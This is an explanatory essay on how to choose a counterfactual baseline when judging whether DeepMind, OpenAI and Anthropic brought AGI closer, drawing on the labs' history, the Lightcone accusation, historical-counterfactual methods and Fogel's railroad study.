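# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when judging whether safety-motivated AI labs sped up AGI

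## The labs, the accusation and the comparison it needs

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading AI companies, and each has founders who warned early that advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. All three still set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Some people who share the founders' fears now believe that these companies brought AGI closer and so left the world less time to prepare. This accusation compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and people who argue about it often have different alternatives in mind without noticing.

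A safety-motivated lab here means an AI developer whose founders gave the danger of advanced AI as a main reason for starting it. The label fits Anthropic closely, OpenAI fairly well and DeepMind only in part.

### From DeepMind to ChatGPT

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. According to a 2023 TIME profile of Legg, their mission was to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then use it to solve humanity's problems. That mission doesn't mention danger, but Legg was thinking about it. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50% and ranked AI as the century's greatest danger. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes him as very candid about the risks in that interview. He later led DeepMind's technical safety team, and he used to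 bring up the risks with job applicants "to see how they react to it".

In an older blog post, Legg showed that he had taken in the warnings about AGI but still wanted people to build it. The post concerned the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 to speed up AI development and that turned to the risks of AI some years later. Its staff seemed to Legg to regard AGI as so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project with a provably correct design could be safe. Legg thought that betting everything on one such project would almost certainly fail, and preferred a parent organisation that would back several promising teams.

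The institute's clearest contribution to DeepMind was access to money. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel funded. According to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in the magazine 1843, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited, and his lecture there was a pretext for getting a minute with Thiel. The magazine's reporters spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis has never explained why he wanted Thiel in particular. The database LittleSis also says that Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and secured his backing. Thiel was hardly motivated by caution, since he had told the 2009 Summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the technology coming too slowly. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who did worry about AI risk, says his fund took no part in the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with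 about 1% of the company. None of this settles whether DeepMind would have found other investors without the Summit.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $600 million, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. The board was to consider the dangers of AI. Hassabis hoped to manage those dangers by gathering the best developers in a single team, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. That hope ended within two years, when Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board and then backed a competitor. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis felt double-crossed.

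The competitor was OpenAI, which Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started as a nonprofit in December 2015. The founders put their concern about AI in writing at the time. In February 2015, Altman blogged that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and the launch announcement mentioned the damage that human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. The founders also feared leaving AGI to Google. The wider AI safety community's contribution is harder to establish. Its members held conferences where future founders discussed AI, but that is far from proof that OpenAI would not exist without them. Their money came after the founding. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good), granted OpenAI $30 million,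 largely to get a board seat and some influence over its decisions.

OpenAI then bet on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside such a model, and OpenAI at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion, and OpenAI sold outside developers access to it. Dario Amodei, who had come to this work from AI safety research, oversaw much of it. Safety was among his reasons. He said in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback. Inside OpenAI he argued for scaling up as fast as possible while delaying release, to keep OpenAI ahead of others who might be less careful. Critics of the labs often return to this episode because the same people were both safety researchers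 and builders of the most capable models of their day.

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflict between Amodei and Altman also played a part. These are unnamed people's recollections five years later, but the company's early conduct also suggests a concern for safety. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its first employees came from the AI safety community. Anthropic's is the only one of the three foundings where concern about risk is both the best documented motive and the most plausible decisive one. The plan also included commercial success. A spokesperson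 told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed in the market.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a chat interface to a model that OpenAI had tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Amodei and other safety researchers had helped develop RLHF in 2017. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. TIME reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had come out of retirement to work on Gemini, the large model the merged group was preparing.

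### The accusation

The best-known wording of the charge comes from *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023). Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, and decided in early 2023 to close it. The announcement includes the internal messages in which Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace had given their reasons. Habryka thought that ideas about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), together with the effective altruism and rationality communities, had "played a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs". He would "feel better about a world where none of these would exist", though he was "quite uncertain" about it. He also accused his own side in a sentence that others have since quoted: "we had a quite large counterfactual effect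 on AI timelines". "Timelines" is the field's word for how long AGI will take to arrive.

In the same messages, Habryka also guessed that research on RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products and so set off a surge of investment, perhaps even an arms race between Microsoft and Google. He suspected that talk about the dangers of AGI had mostly made people more excited to build it. He observed that people worried about AGI had done a very large part of the work towards it, and inferred from this that they had probably made a real difference.

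Readers discussed the accusation in the comments, and some put it more strongly. One wrote that it sometimes felt as if concern about AI risk had "created the current situation", and that without it machine learning engineers "would just be optimizing another person's clicks". Another, who had once heard part of a conversation in which Habryka discussed the point, could not tell whether "quite large" meant at most four years or more than a decade.

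Some people who do not regret the effect also accept that it happened. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, quoted Habryka's passage in April 2023 and called the influence of these movements "truly remarkable", while giving it "a different valence". He went further than Habryka in writing that "the Doomsters are de facto the greatest accelerationists". His agreement adds less support than it may seem to, because he offered no estimate of what would have happened without the movements, and part of his argument is a separate claim that talk of doom gives the national security establishment influence over AI.

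The question has become more pressing since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The day before, the open letter *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

### Compared with what

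Habryka and the commenter who wrote about clicks agree that the AI safety community sped things up, but they compare what happened with different worlds. Habryka's words suggest a world without three particular companies, while the commenter imagined one in which the whole field's engineers work on advertising. AGI might come much later in the commenter's world than in Habryka's, so an estimate that holds for one may be badly wrong for the other.

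A baseline is the alternative history with which one compares the actual one. Acceleration is then a subtraction:

acceleration = AGI date in the baseline − AGI date in actual history

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives in 2030. The labs sped it up by six years if it would otherwise have come in 2036, and by one year if it would otherwise have come in 2031. If the baseline date is 2029, they delayed it by a year. All of these statements can be true together because each is relative to a different baseline. The claim "they sped it up" leaves the baseline unspecified, so two people who dispute it may both be right relative to their own baselines.

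The actual and counterfactual dates are both estimates, since AGI, as most people use the term, has not arrived yet. The difference between them can still be easier to judge than either date. Someone who thinks AGI is technically harder than others believe will usually put both dates later, so much of that disagreement cancels out when one date is subtracted from the other.

Habryka's inference from the large share of work done by worried people faces a separate problem, replaceability, which is the degree to which someone else would have produced the same effect if a person or lab had not acted. Suppose a lab trains an important model in 2020, and without that lab a competitor would have trained an equal one in 2021. The lab did all of the work, but without it the model would have arrived one year later. If the competitor had been a month behind, the lab would have been almost entirely replaceable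 in this respect, and the size of its contribution would not show how much difference it made. A lab's replaceability also depends on the baseline, because the baseline determines who else is there to do the work. Google's research groups, for example, are candidates if the baseline removes only OpenAI, but not if it removes all corporate AI research.

Anyone who judges whether the labs sped things up also has to say what came earlier. The simplest claim is that without the labs, people would have waited longer for a chatbot as good as ChatGPT. Another is that money arrived earlier. The code red and the merger at Google are evidence for this, as is the surge that Habryka attributed to RLHF. But the accusation as he worded it is about AGI itself, and neither a product launch nor a jump in spending is direct evidence that AGI will arrive sooner.

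A small calculation shows how much these can differ. Suppose a product appears two years earlier than in the baseline, and the investment that follows raises the pace of AI progress by 25%. In those two years, actual history sees as much progress as 2.5 years would have brought at the old pace, while the baseline sees 2 years' worth. The baseline then gets the same investment and makes up the missing half-year at the faster pace, which takes 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 years, so AGI comes about five months earlier than in the baseline. In general, a head start of *h* years that multiplies the pace by *m* brings AGI forward by *h*(1 − 1/*m*) years, provided that AGI arrives after the baseline has caught up in spending. Even if the pace doubled, a two-year head start would bring AGI forward by only one year.

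The formula assumes that the baseline eventually gets the same burst of investment, and much of the disagreement is about this assumption. If no other company would have shown investors that such a product could make money, the head start could be far longer than two years. If chips or ideas, rather than money, limit progress, *m* is close to 1, and even a long head start brings AGI forward very little.

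Four baselines recur in arguments about the labs:

- In a mostly academic field, universities and small research groups go on publishing, and nobody spends corporate sums on training ever larger models.
- In a world without safety-motivated labs, nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, while Google, Meta and the rest of the industry pursue their own research.
- Under a Google monopoly, Google buys DeepMind as it actually did, and no OpenAI appears to challenge it.
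- With other founders, similar labs start at about the same time, but the people who run them have no particular fear of AGI.

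## Stating what is removed from history, when, and what takes its place

The world without safety-motivated labs comes from a removal, meaning a change to actual history. One takes out DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then works out what would have happened. The Google monopoly is a possible result of a removal, one that some people expect would follow from removing OpenAI. Someone who uses it as the baseline has therefore already made a prediction, often without defending it, and has excluded the other ways a world without OpenAI might have gone.

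Each of the remaining two baselines can be a removal or a prediction. "Other founders" is a removal if we delete the founders' fear of AGI but keep the labs, and a prediction if we delete the labs and expect somebody else to start similar ones. A mostly academic field is a removal if we stipulate that no company spends heavily on AI, and a prediction if we think companies would not have done so without the labs' example.

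Four steps, taken in order, keep removals and predictions apart:

1. Name what to remove: a person, a lab, a class of labs or a motive.
2. Fix the divergence date, the moment at which the alternative history departs from the actual one.
3. Keep everything before that date as it was.
4. Predict what fills the gap, and give each possible outcome a probability.

### What exactly to take out

Habryka wishes for a world where none of the three labs exist, but leaves open what happens to the people in them. If Anthropic is removed in 2021, its seven founders might have stayed at OpenAI and sped up its research. Removing Dario Amodei early enough also removes one of the main people behind GPT-3. If the founders had instead never feared AGI, they would still have had the same abilities, and perhaps the companies would still have existed. There is no reason to expect these baselines to give the same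 estimate of how many months AGI was sped up.

How something is removed from history can also matter. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) gives the example of a kitchen with no oatmeal one morning. If the children had eaten the oatmeal, there would still have been bread for breakfast, but if nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, OpenAI might be missing because Musk and Altman fell out in 2015, in which case plenty of wealthy people would still be worried about AI risk. Or it might be missing because no wealthy person ever took AI risk seriously, a much larger change that would also affect events before 2015, including Tallinn's investment in DeepMind.

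Virmajoki does not find this problem very serious. The remedy is to remove only the thing in question, as if the oatmeal had vanished, and to ignore any puzzlement its disappearance would cause. For a lab, this means the founders never start the company and keep doing whatever they were doing, with all the beliefs and contacts they actually had at the time. This is somewhat artificial, but everyone can apply it in the same way.

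### Changing as little as possible

There are endless possible worlds without OpenAI, including worlds without computers. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis ranked possible worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* notes that worlds can tie. On Lewis's account, "without OpenAI, Google would have dominated AI" is true if Google dominates in the closest worlds that lack OpenAI. Worlds without computers are too remote to count. But a world in which Google dominates and a world in which a different challenger appears may tie for closest. In that case, we can say only that Google might have dominated, not that it would have, and the best we can do is assign probabilities to the two outcomes.

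Political scientists use a version of the same idea called the minimal-rewrite rule, one of six criteria for historical counterfactuals that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in 1996. Under this rule, the analyst should start from a change that contradicts as few well-established facts as possible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, uses the US presidential election of 2000 as an example. A few disputed ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore president, so the analyst has to change very little. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a poorer starting point, because whatever made the country democratic would have changed many other things too.

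By this standard, removing OpenAI requires only a small change to history, since a handful of people would just have to fail to agree in 2015. Removing DeepMind may also require a fairly small change, if its funding depended on a short conversation with Thiel. Removing all three labs is harder, because it requires either three separate accidents over eleven years or one deep change, such as nobody worrying about AGI. Removing large corporate spending from the field requires the biggest change of the four baselines, because many companies would have to pass up the same opportunity for years.

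Virmajoki argues, however, that the rule is not universal, since a far-fetched change to history can still reveal what caused what. But there may be no comparable real case to check the answer against. It is legitimate to ask about a change as large as nobody having feared AGI, but the answer is likely to be less certain than if the question were about OpenAI alone.

Levy also points out that the minimal-rewrite rule applies to the starting change, not to its consequences. If we removed OpenAI and then picked the outcome most like actual history, another company would release an equally good chatbot on the same day. Picking outcomes this way would make every lab seem almost perfectly replaceable, without any evidence. How easily OpenAI could have failed to appear is a separate question from how much its absence would have mattered. For example, a Gore presidency is easy to imagine, but it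 is much harder to say whether Gore would have invaded Iraq. Frank Harvey, whose book on the subject Levy discusses, concluded that he probably would have.

### Choosing the date

The foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were linked, so removing one lab from history can also remove the other two, and the date of the removal can matter as much as which lab is named. Removing DeepMind in 2010 also removes much of the reason for founding OpenAI, because Google would be less alarming without DeepMind, and Musk and Hoffman would never attend the safety board meeting. Without OpenAI, Anthropic might not be founded either.

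| Removal | What has already happened | What probably disappears too |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | Neither of the other labs exists | Much of the reason for OpenAI, and perhaps Anthropic |
| OpenAI, December 2015 | Google owns DeepMind, and Musk and Hoffman are worried | GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT, and Anthropic as we know it |
| Anthropic, 2021 | OpenAI has trained GPT-3 and sells access to it | Anthropic's models and the competition they bring |
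| OpenAI, 29 November 2022 | GPT-3, RLHF and Anthropic all exist | ChatGPT, and perhaps Google's "code red" |

The second and fourth rows both remove OpenAI. An estimate for the fourth measures the effect of ChatGPT and everything OpenAI did afterwards, but leaves out whatever OpenAI had already done to show that large language models work. Two people could both say "without OpenAI" and be thinking of dates seven years apart, if one thinks GPT-3 was the decisive event and the other thinks ChatGPT was.

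Removing a lab from an earlier date captures more of its influence but makes the prediction of what would have happened less reliable. Levy advises keeping the interval between the change and the outcome short, because each additional causal step is another point where events could go differently. If a story about the world without DeepMind has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being right. Adding detail to an alternative history can make it feel more convincing while making it less likely.

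People often break the rule about keeping earlier history constant by using hindsight. In a baseline that departs from actual history in December 2015, nobody yet knows that training ever larger language models will work well. Google's managers would have to discover this, and because we already know it, we may underestimate how long they would take. The dates of later events can also mislead us. If a competitor matched one of OpenAI's models a year after its release, it may have done so because OpenAI had shown that it was possible. In that case, the date is weak evidence of when the competitor would have succeeded alone.

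### Predicting what fills the gap

Removing something from history usually leaves in place the pressures that produced it. Levy discusses the Vietcong's 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku, which many people see as an important cause of US escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would soon come along. Similarly, if we remove OpenAI in December 2015, Musk and Hoffman are still as rich and as worried about DeepMind, and they might have backed another group the following year.

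People in the baseline can also anticipate events and act before they happen. Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, Russia's growing strength would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917 and made a world war much less likely. Levy answers that German leaders would have foreseen this and had a strong reason to fight before it happened. Similarly, if Google had pulled far ahead, other companies and investors would have noticed, and some would have tried to stop it from gaining a monopoly.

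These considerations rarely leave only one plausible outcome, so a prediction should normally have several branches. Take an invented example. Someone removes OpenAI in December 2015 and estimates the following:

- There is a 50% chance that Google dominates the field, and AGI comes 18 months later than in actual history.
- There is a 40% chance that other founders fill the gap, and AGI comes 2 months later.
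- There is a 10% chance that the whole field moves much more slowly, and AGI comes 48 months later.

The expected acceleration is the sum of each delay multiplied by its probability:

0.5 × 18 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 48 = 9 + 0.8 + 4.8 = 14.6 months

The 14.6-month delay is a probability-weighted average of three branches, none of which has that delay itself, so the branches should be reported next to it. The slow-field branch contributes a third of the total despite having only a 10% chance. Doubling that chance to 20% and cutting Google dominance to 40% would raise the average to 17.6 months. Swapping the probabilities of Google dominance and other founders would lower it only to 13 months. In this example, then, it would be more useful to argue about the slow-field branch than about which of the other two is more likely.

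Someone who says that OpenAI brought AGI forward by 18 months "compared with a Google monopoly", or by 2 months "compared with other founders", is reporting only one branch of this calculation. For anyone who accepts the removal and the probabilities, the full answer is 14.6 months.

Averaging makes sense here because only one of the branches would have happened, and the probabilities express uncertainty about which. It does not make sense across different removals. If, for example, removing all three labs in their founding years would delay AGI by 40 months, averaging that with the 14.6 months for removing one lab would give 27.3 months, which is not the effect of any removal. Whether to remove one lab or three depends on the question being asked, so evidence about AI cannot supply probabilities for weighting the two estimates. A report should give both numbers separately, each with its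 own removal and date.

### Fogel's railroads

The economic historian Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is the best-known demonstration of how much depends on the replacement. It estimates how the American economy of 1890 would have managed with water and wagon transport instead of railroads, which most historians had considered indispensable to the country's growth in the nineteenth century.

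Fogel's first point resembles the one about labs that do a large share of the work. As Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains, the fact that everyone used railroads does not prove that they were very valuable. If they had been only slightly cheaper than canals and just as good in every other way, they would have taken all the traffic while making little difference to the economy. Fogel therefore measured the "social saving", which is the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without railroads:

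social saving = (unit cost without railroads − unit cost with railroads) × quantity shipped

The unit cost without railroads depends on what people would have used instead. Leunig reports that if wagons had been the only alternative, railroads would have saved more than a third of national income in 1890. Fogel's first estimate, with canals as the alternative, was about 1%. That estimate covers only farm products moving between regions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the choice of alternative clearly mattered a lot.

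Fogel's figures for farm products moving *within* regions isolate the effect better. According to a review essay by the economic historian Lance Davis, railroads saved 2.8% of gross national product on this traffic, assuming that without them nobody would have dug more canals or improved more roads. Assuming people would have done both, the saving was only 1.2%. A second method, based on the value of the farmland that people would have abandoned without railroads, gave 2.1% and 1.0%. Allowing the economy to adapt therefore cut the measured benefit of the railroads by more than half, even though the removal was the same. The extra canals helped because wagons were expensive and a canal closer to the farm meant a shorter wagon journey. Leunig notes that 85% of the saving on the first method came from replacing wagons.

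Fogel supported his claim that people would have built the extra canals by proposing 37 of them, totaling 5,000 miles, and using detailed maps to check the routes and gradients. A claim that other founders would have replaced OpenAI should come with similar detail about who they were, where the money and researchers would have come from, and how long they would have taken to start.

Davis also expresses the book's main conclusion as a delay. Without railroads, the United States would not have reached its income level of 1 January 1890 until 31 March 1890. The acceleration of AGI would also be measured as a length of time. This three-month delay is strikingly small for a technology that had transformed the country's transport.

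One objection to Fogel's conclusion is that his counterfactual is inconsistent. Fogel suggested that without railroads, people might have developed the internal combustion engine and the car sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied, as Levy recounts, that the technology needed for cars would also have made railroads possible, so one cannot assume that technology and rule out railroads. Arguments about labs can fail in the same way. Someone might say both that scaling up language models was such an obvious idea that Google would have pursued it anyway, and that nobody but OpenAI's founders would have challenged Google. If the idea was that obvious, other potential founders could have seen it too.

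A more recent challenge concerns what else one holds fixed. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) used county-level manufacturing data to estimate a benefit that Fogel's method leaves out. Many counties produced less than was efficient, so an extra dollar spent there on materials, labour or capital brought in more than a dollar of revenue. Railroads encouraged those counties to expand. With the US population held at its 1890 level, Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that national productivity would have been 5.5% lower without railroads, on top of the 2.7% loss they take from Fogel. But many Americans then were recent immigrants, and fewer might have come to a poorer country. When they let the population shrink until workers were as well off as before, the loss rose to 27%. They also found that Fogel's extra canals would have made up for only a small part of the losses.

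AI researchers and investors correspond roughly to that population. If one removes OpenAI but assumes that as many people and as much money would have gone into AI anyway, its absence mostly moves work to other companies. If some of those people would have stayed in physics or finance, and some of the money would have gone elsewhere, the delay could be several times as long.

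## Compared with an AI field that stayed mostly academic

The broadest of the four baselines assumes that neural network research stayed in universities, without heavy corporate spending. AGI would almost certainly come much later in that case. But this baseline removes much more from history than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the delay doesn't measure how much those three labs sped up AGI.

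### Why academic work stayed small

Training a large neural network takes a lot of computing, most of it done on GPUs. Around 2019, PhD students in top labs at MIT and Stanford considered ten GPUs a luxury, and students in India were lucky to share one. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year and then built it a machine with 10,000 GPUs, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just built ‘one of the top five most powerful’ supercomputers* (2020). OpenAI could therefore use about a thousand times as many GPUs on one model as a well-supplied student.

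Academics are still short of chips. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic AI researchers and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time, and that 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and mostly PhD students, but a survey of 312 natural language processing researchers, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), found a similar imbalance. About 230 respondents reported how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen had more than 100 each and together had 86% of the total, while the least-equipped 88% had under 10%, or roughly five GPUs each. Respondents at large companies had more GPUs than those at universities.

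Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated that an academic with four A100s, data-centre GPUs that cost about $19,000 each, would need 18 days to train a language model with 1 billion parameters. That model would be somewhat smaller than GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained five years earlier. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days. GPT-3 is about 25 times larger than that second model, and OpenAI trained it on roughly the same amount of text. If training time grows in proportion to model size, the same four chips would need nearly 12 years to train GPT-3, even if it fitted into their memory.

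Much of the gap is due to money. The US government's non-defence agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about as much as Google's parent company spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Grants are also getting harder to win. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%.

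As a result, companies now build nearly all the large models. Their share of the ten biggest rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey, covers a broader set of notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 from 2025, universities produced one, and most of the rest were collaborations between the two.

Many researchers moved to companies too. Stanford HAI's 2024 index reports that new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada split almost evenly between companies and universities in 2011, but that over 70% were going to companies by 2022. The companies' share had fallen to about 63% by 2024, with 32% taking academic jobs, according to the 2026 index.

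Today's universities are therefore an unreliable guide to universities in the baseline. Many researchers who left for companies would have stayed. But the number of new AI PhDs taking jobs in companies, universities and government rose from 154 in 2010 to 442 in 2024, and fewer students might have chosen the subject without the prospect of well-paid company jobs.

Governments might also have bought the chips. Swiss universities, for example, were about to share 10,000 GPUs of a newer type than OpenAI's, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. But Switzerland made that plan after companies had shown what large models could do, so it is weak evidence that any government would have done the same without that example. Anyone who uses this baseline has to state whether they assume public funding stays small, because the length of the delay depends on it.

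### What has to disappear

Accounts of the commercial move into AI often begin with AlexNet, a neural network that identifies what is in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, developed it in 2012 with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025), the historian Hansen Hsu writes that they trained it on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards, in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. AlexNet can stay in the baseline because it was academic work on a small budget.

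This baseline has to exclude the companies' response. Google bought the three researchers' startup in 2013 for $44 million, according to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023). In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, says the company won Hinton over by offering models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Facebook started its own group in September 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run it.

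A baseline without corporate AI has to depart from actual history by 2011 at the latest. Removing only what followed AlexNet, which Krizhevsky presented in October 2012, would leave in earlier work at two companies. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, helped set up Google Brain in 2011, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). Google Brain's best-known experiment used 1,000 computers and 10 million images from YouTube videos to train a network that learned to recognise cats without being told what a cat was. Baidu, China's largest search company, dates its own work on neural networks to July 2012 in *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL*, a conference entry by its research lab.

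| Date | Step to remove | Did it involve a safety-motivated lab? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Legg, Hassabis and Suleyman found DeepMind | Yes |
| 2011 | Google sets up Google Brain | No |
| July 2012 | Baidu starts applying neural networks to its products | No |
| 2013 | Google buys Hinton's startup | No |
| September 2013 | Facebook starts an AI group | No |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Yes |
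| May 2014 | Baidu hires Ng to lead its research | No |
| December 2015 | Musk, Altman and others start OpenAI | Yes |
| 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI | Yes |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found Anthropic | Yes |

Most of the commercial steps before OpenAI did not involve a safety-motivated lab, but DeepMind is an important exception. Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic in the field, estimated in 2014 that the world had about 50 experts in deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and that DeepMind employed about a dozen of them. Those experts would still have existed without DeepMind, though, and Google and Facebook were already hiring.

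Technology companies had ordinary business reasons to invest in AI. Baidu cut its speech recognition errors by a quarter after switching to neural networks. It also used them to predict which advertisements people would click on, and its chief executive told investors that the technology had helped raise profits. In 2014 the company planned to spend $300 million over five years on a new lab and a development office in Silicon Valley. According to *Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in The Economist, technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. OpenAI was founded in the last weeks of 2015, after this growth in spending was well under way.

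### How much of the acceleration belongs to the labs

Suppose again that AGI arrives in 2030. Suppose also that it would have come in 2032 without the three safety-motivated labs, and in 2050 if no company had invested heavily either. These dates are invented, but they show how the academic baseline can mislead:

- Removing the labs alone gives an acceleration of 2 years.
- Removing the labs and all corporate investment gives an acceleration of 20 years.

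If someone compares actual history with a world where AI stayed mostly academic and concludes that the safety-motivated labs brought AGI forward by 20 years, they are blaming the labs for decisions made at Google, Facebook and Baidu. In this example, 18 of the 20 years appear only when the baseline removes those companies' investments as well as the labs.

The labs caused some of the corporate spending, including some of Google's after ChatGPT and possibly some earlier spending. But the 2-year figure should already include that effect. Anyone who removes only the labs must still predict how much Google and the others would have spent without them, and if they would have spent far less, the acceleration will be well above 2 years. Anyone who instead assumes there would have been no corporate spending skips this prediction and blames the labs for all of that spending.

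The labs also depended on the companies. Google funded DeepMind from 2014, and OpenAI trained its large models on Microsoft's computers. If no company had been willing to pay for AI, the labs might have been little bigger than a university department.

### Would anyone else have paid for large models?

The strongest argument for the academic baseline is that companies wanted neural networks for their products but would not have paid for enormous ones. A speech recogniser or an advertising system needs only a limited amount of computing. In 2014, Bengio said that industry wanted to apply deep learning to its own tasks and that this work was still far from true AI. Spending millions of dollars on a single general-purpose model, with no product planned, made sense mainly to people who thought it might lead to AGI.

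OpenAI's history offers some support for this. Fortune reports that when Sam Altman sought money from Microsoft, he told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that OpenAI's mission was to build AGI, which he thought would be "the most important technological development in human history". Amodei then wanted to use all 10,000 of Microsoft's GPUs on one language model. Many people thought the plan absurd at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. A Chinese AI researcher said in 2023 that no team in China would have got $1 billion for such an expensive technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for.

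But Microsoft needed more than the vision before it invested. Bill Gates wanted an AI that could digest books and help with research, and he opposed the deal until OpenAI's researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019. The belief in scale also began outside the safety-motivated labs. Sutskever already thought in 2011, as a student in Toronto, that neural networks would improve with more data, and Hsu describes how Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to try this on a large collection of images. Google was using the promise of bigger models to recruit Hinton two years before OpenAI existed.

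If the argument about vision is right, it supports a different baseline from the mostly academic one it is meant to defend. It describes a commercial field in which Google, Facebook and Baidu employ many AI researchers, train medium-sized models for search, translation and advertising, and have far more money and chips than a university. The argument is therefore better used to predict what those companies would have done without the safety-motivated labs. Google's slowness to build on its own language research after 2017 is also relevant to that prediction.

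The main reply to the argument is that large models would have become cheap enough for people to build without unusual foresight. A commenter on the Lightcone announcement argued that video games and other industries would have kept paying for better chips. As computing got cheaper, more people could have tried a large model, until one of them got a result that investors noticed. The commenter expected that even a ten-year head start would have brought AGI forward by less than four years, partly because of hardware overhang, in which cheap computing power accumulates unused and speeds up later progress.

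As a rough calculation, suppose a training run costs $5 million in 2020 and the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. Cheaper chips alone would cut the cost of the same run to about $310,000 by 2030. If better methods also halve the computing it needs every two and a half years, the cost falls to about $20,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover.

Something like this happened to Google Brain. MIT Technology Review reports that in 2013 a Stanford team led by Adam Coates used off-the-shelf graphics chips to build a network for $20,000 that roughly matched Google's at a fiftieth of the cost. The example is a little too favourable to the reply, because Coates was working in Ng's research group and so already knew that the larger experiment had succeeded.

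Gaming chips are also limited by their memory. At the prices Khandelwal and colleagues give, a $1,300 gaming card does about three times as much arithmetic per dollar as an A100, but it has less than a third of the memory, which matters more as models grow. Four gaming cards would take about four times as long as four A100s to train the 1-billion-parameter model, and ten times as long to train the 6.9-billion-parameter one. Without demand from AI companies, Nvidia would have had less reason to develop chips with so much memory, so progress in the baseline would probably be slower than you would expect from the price of gaming cards.

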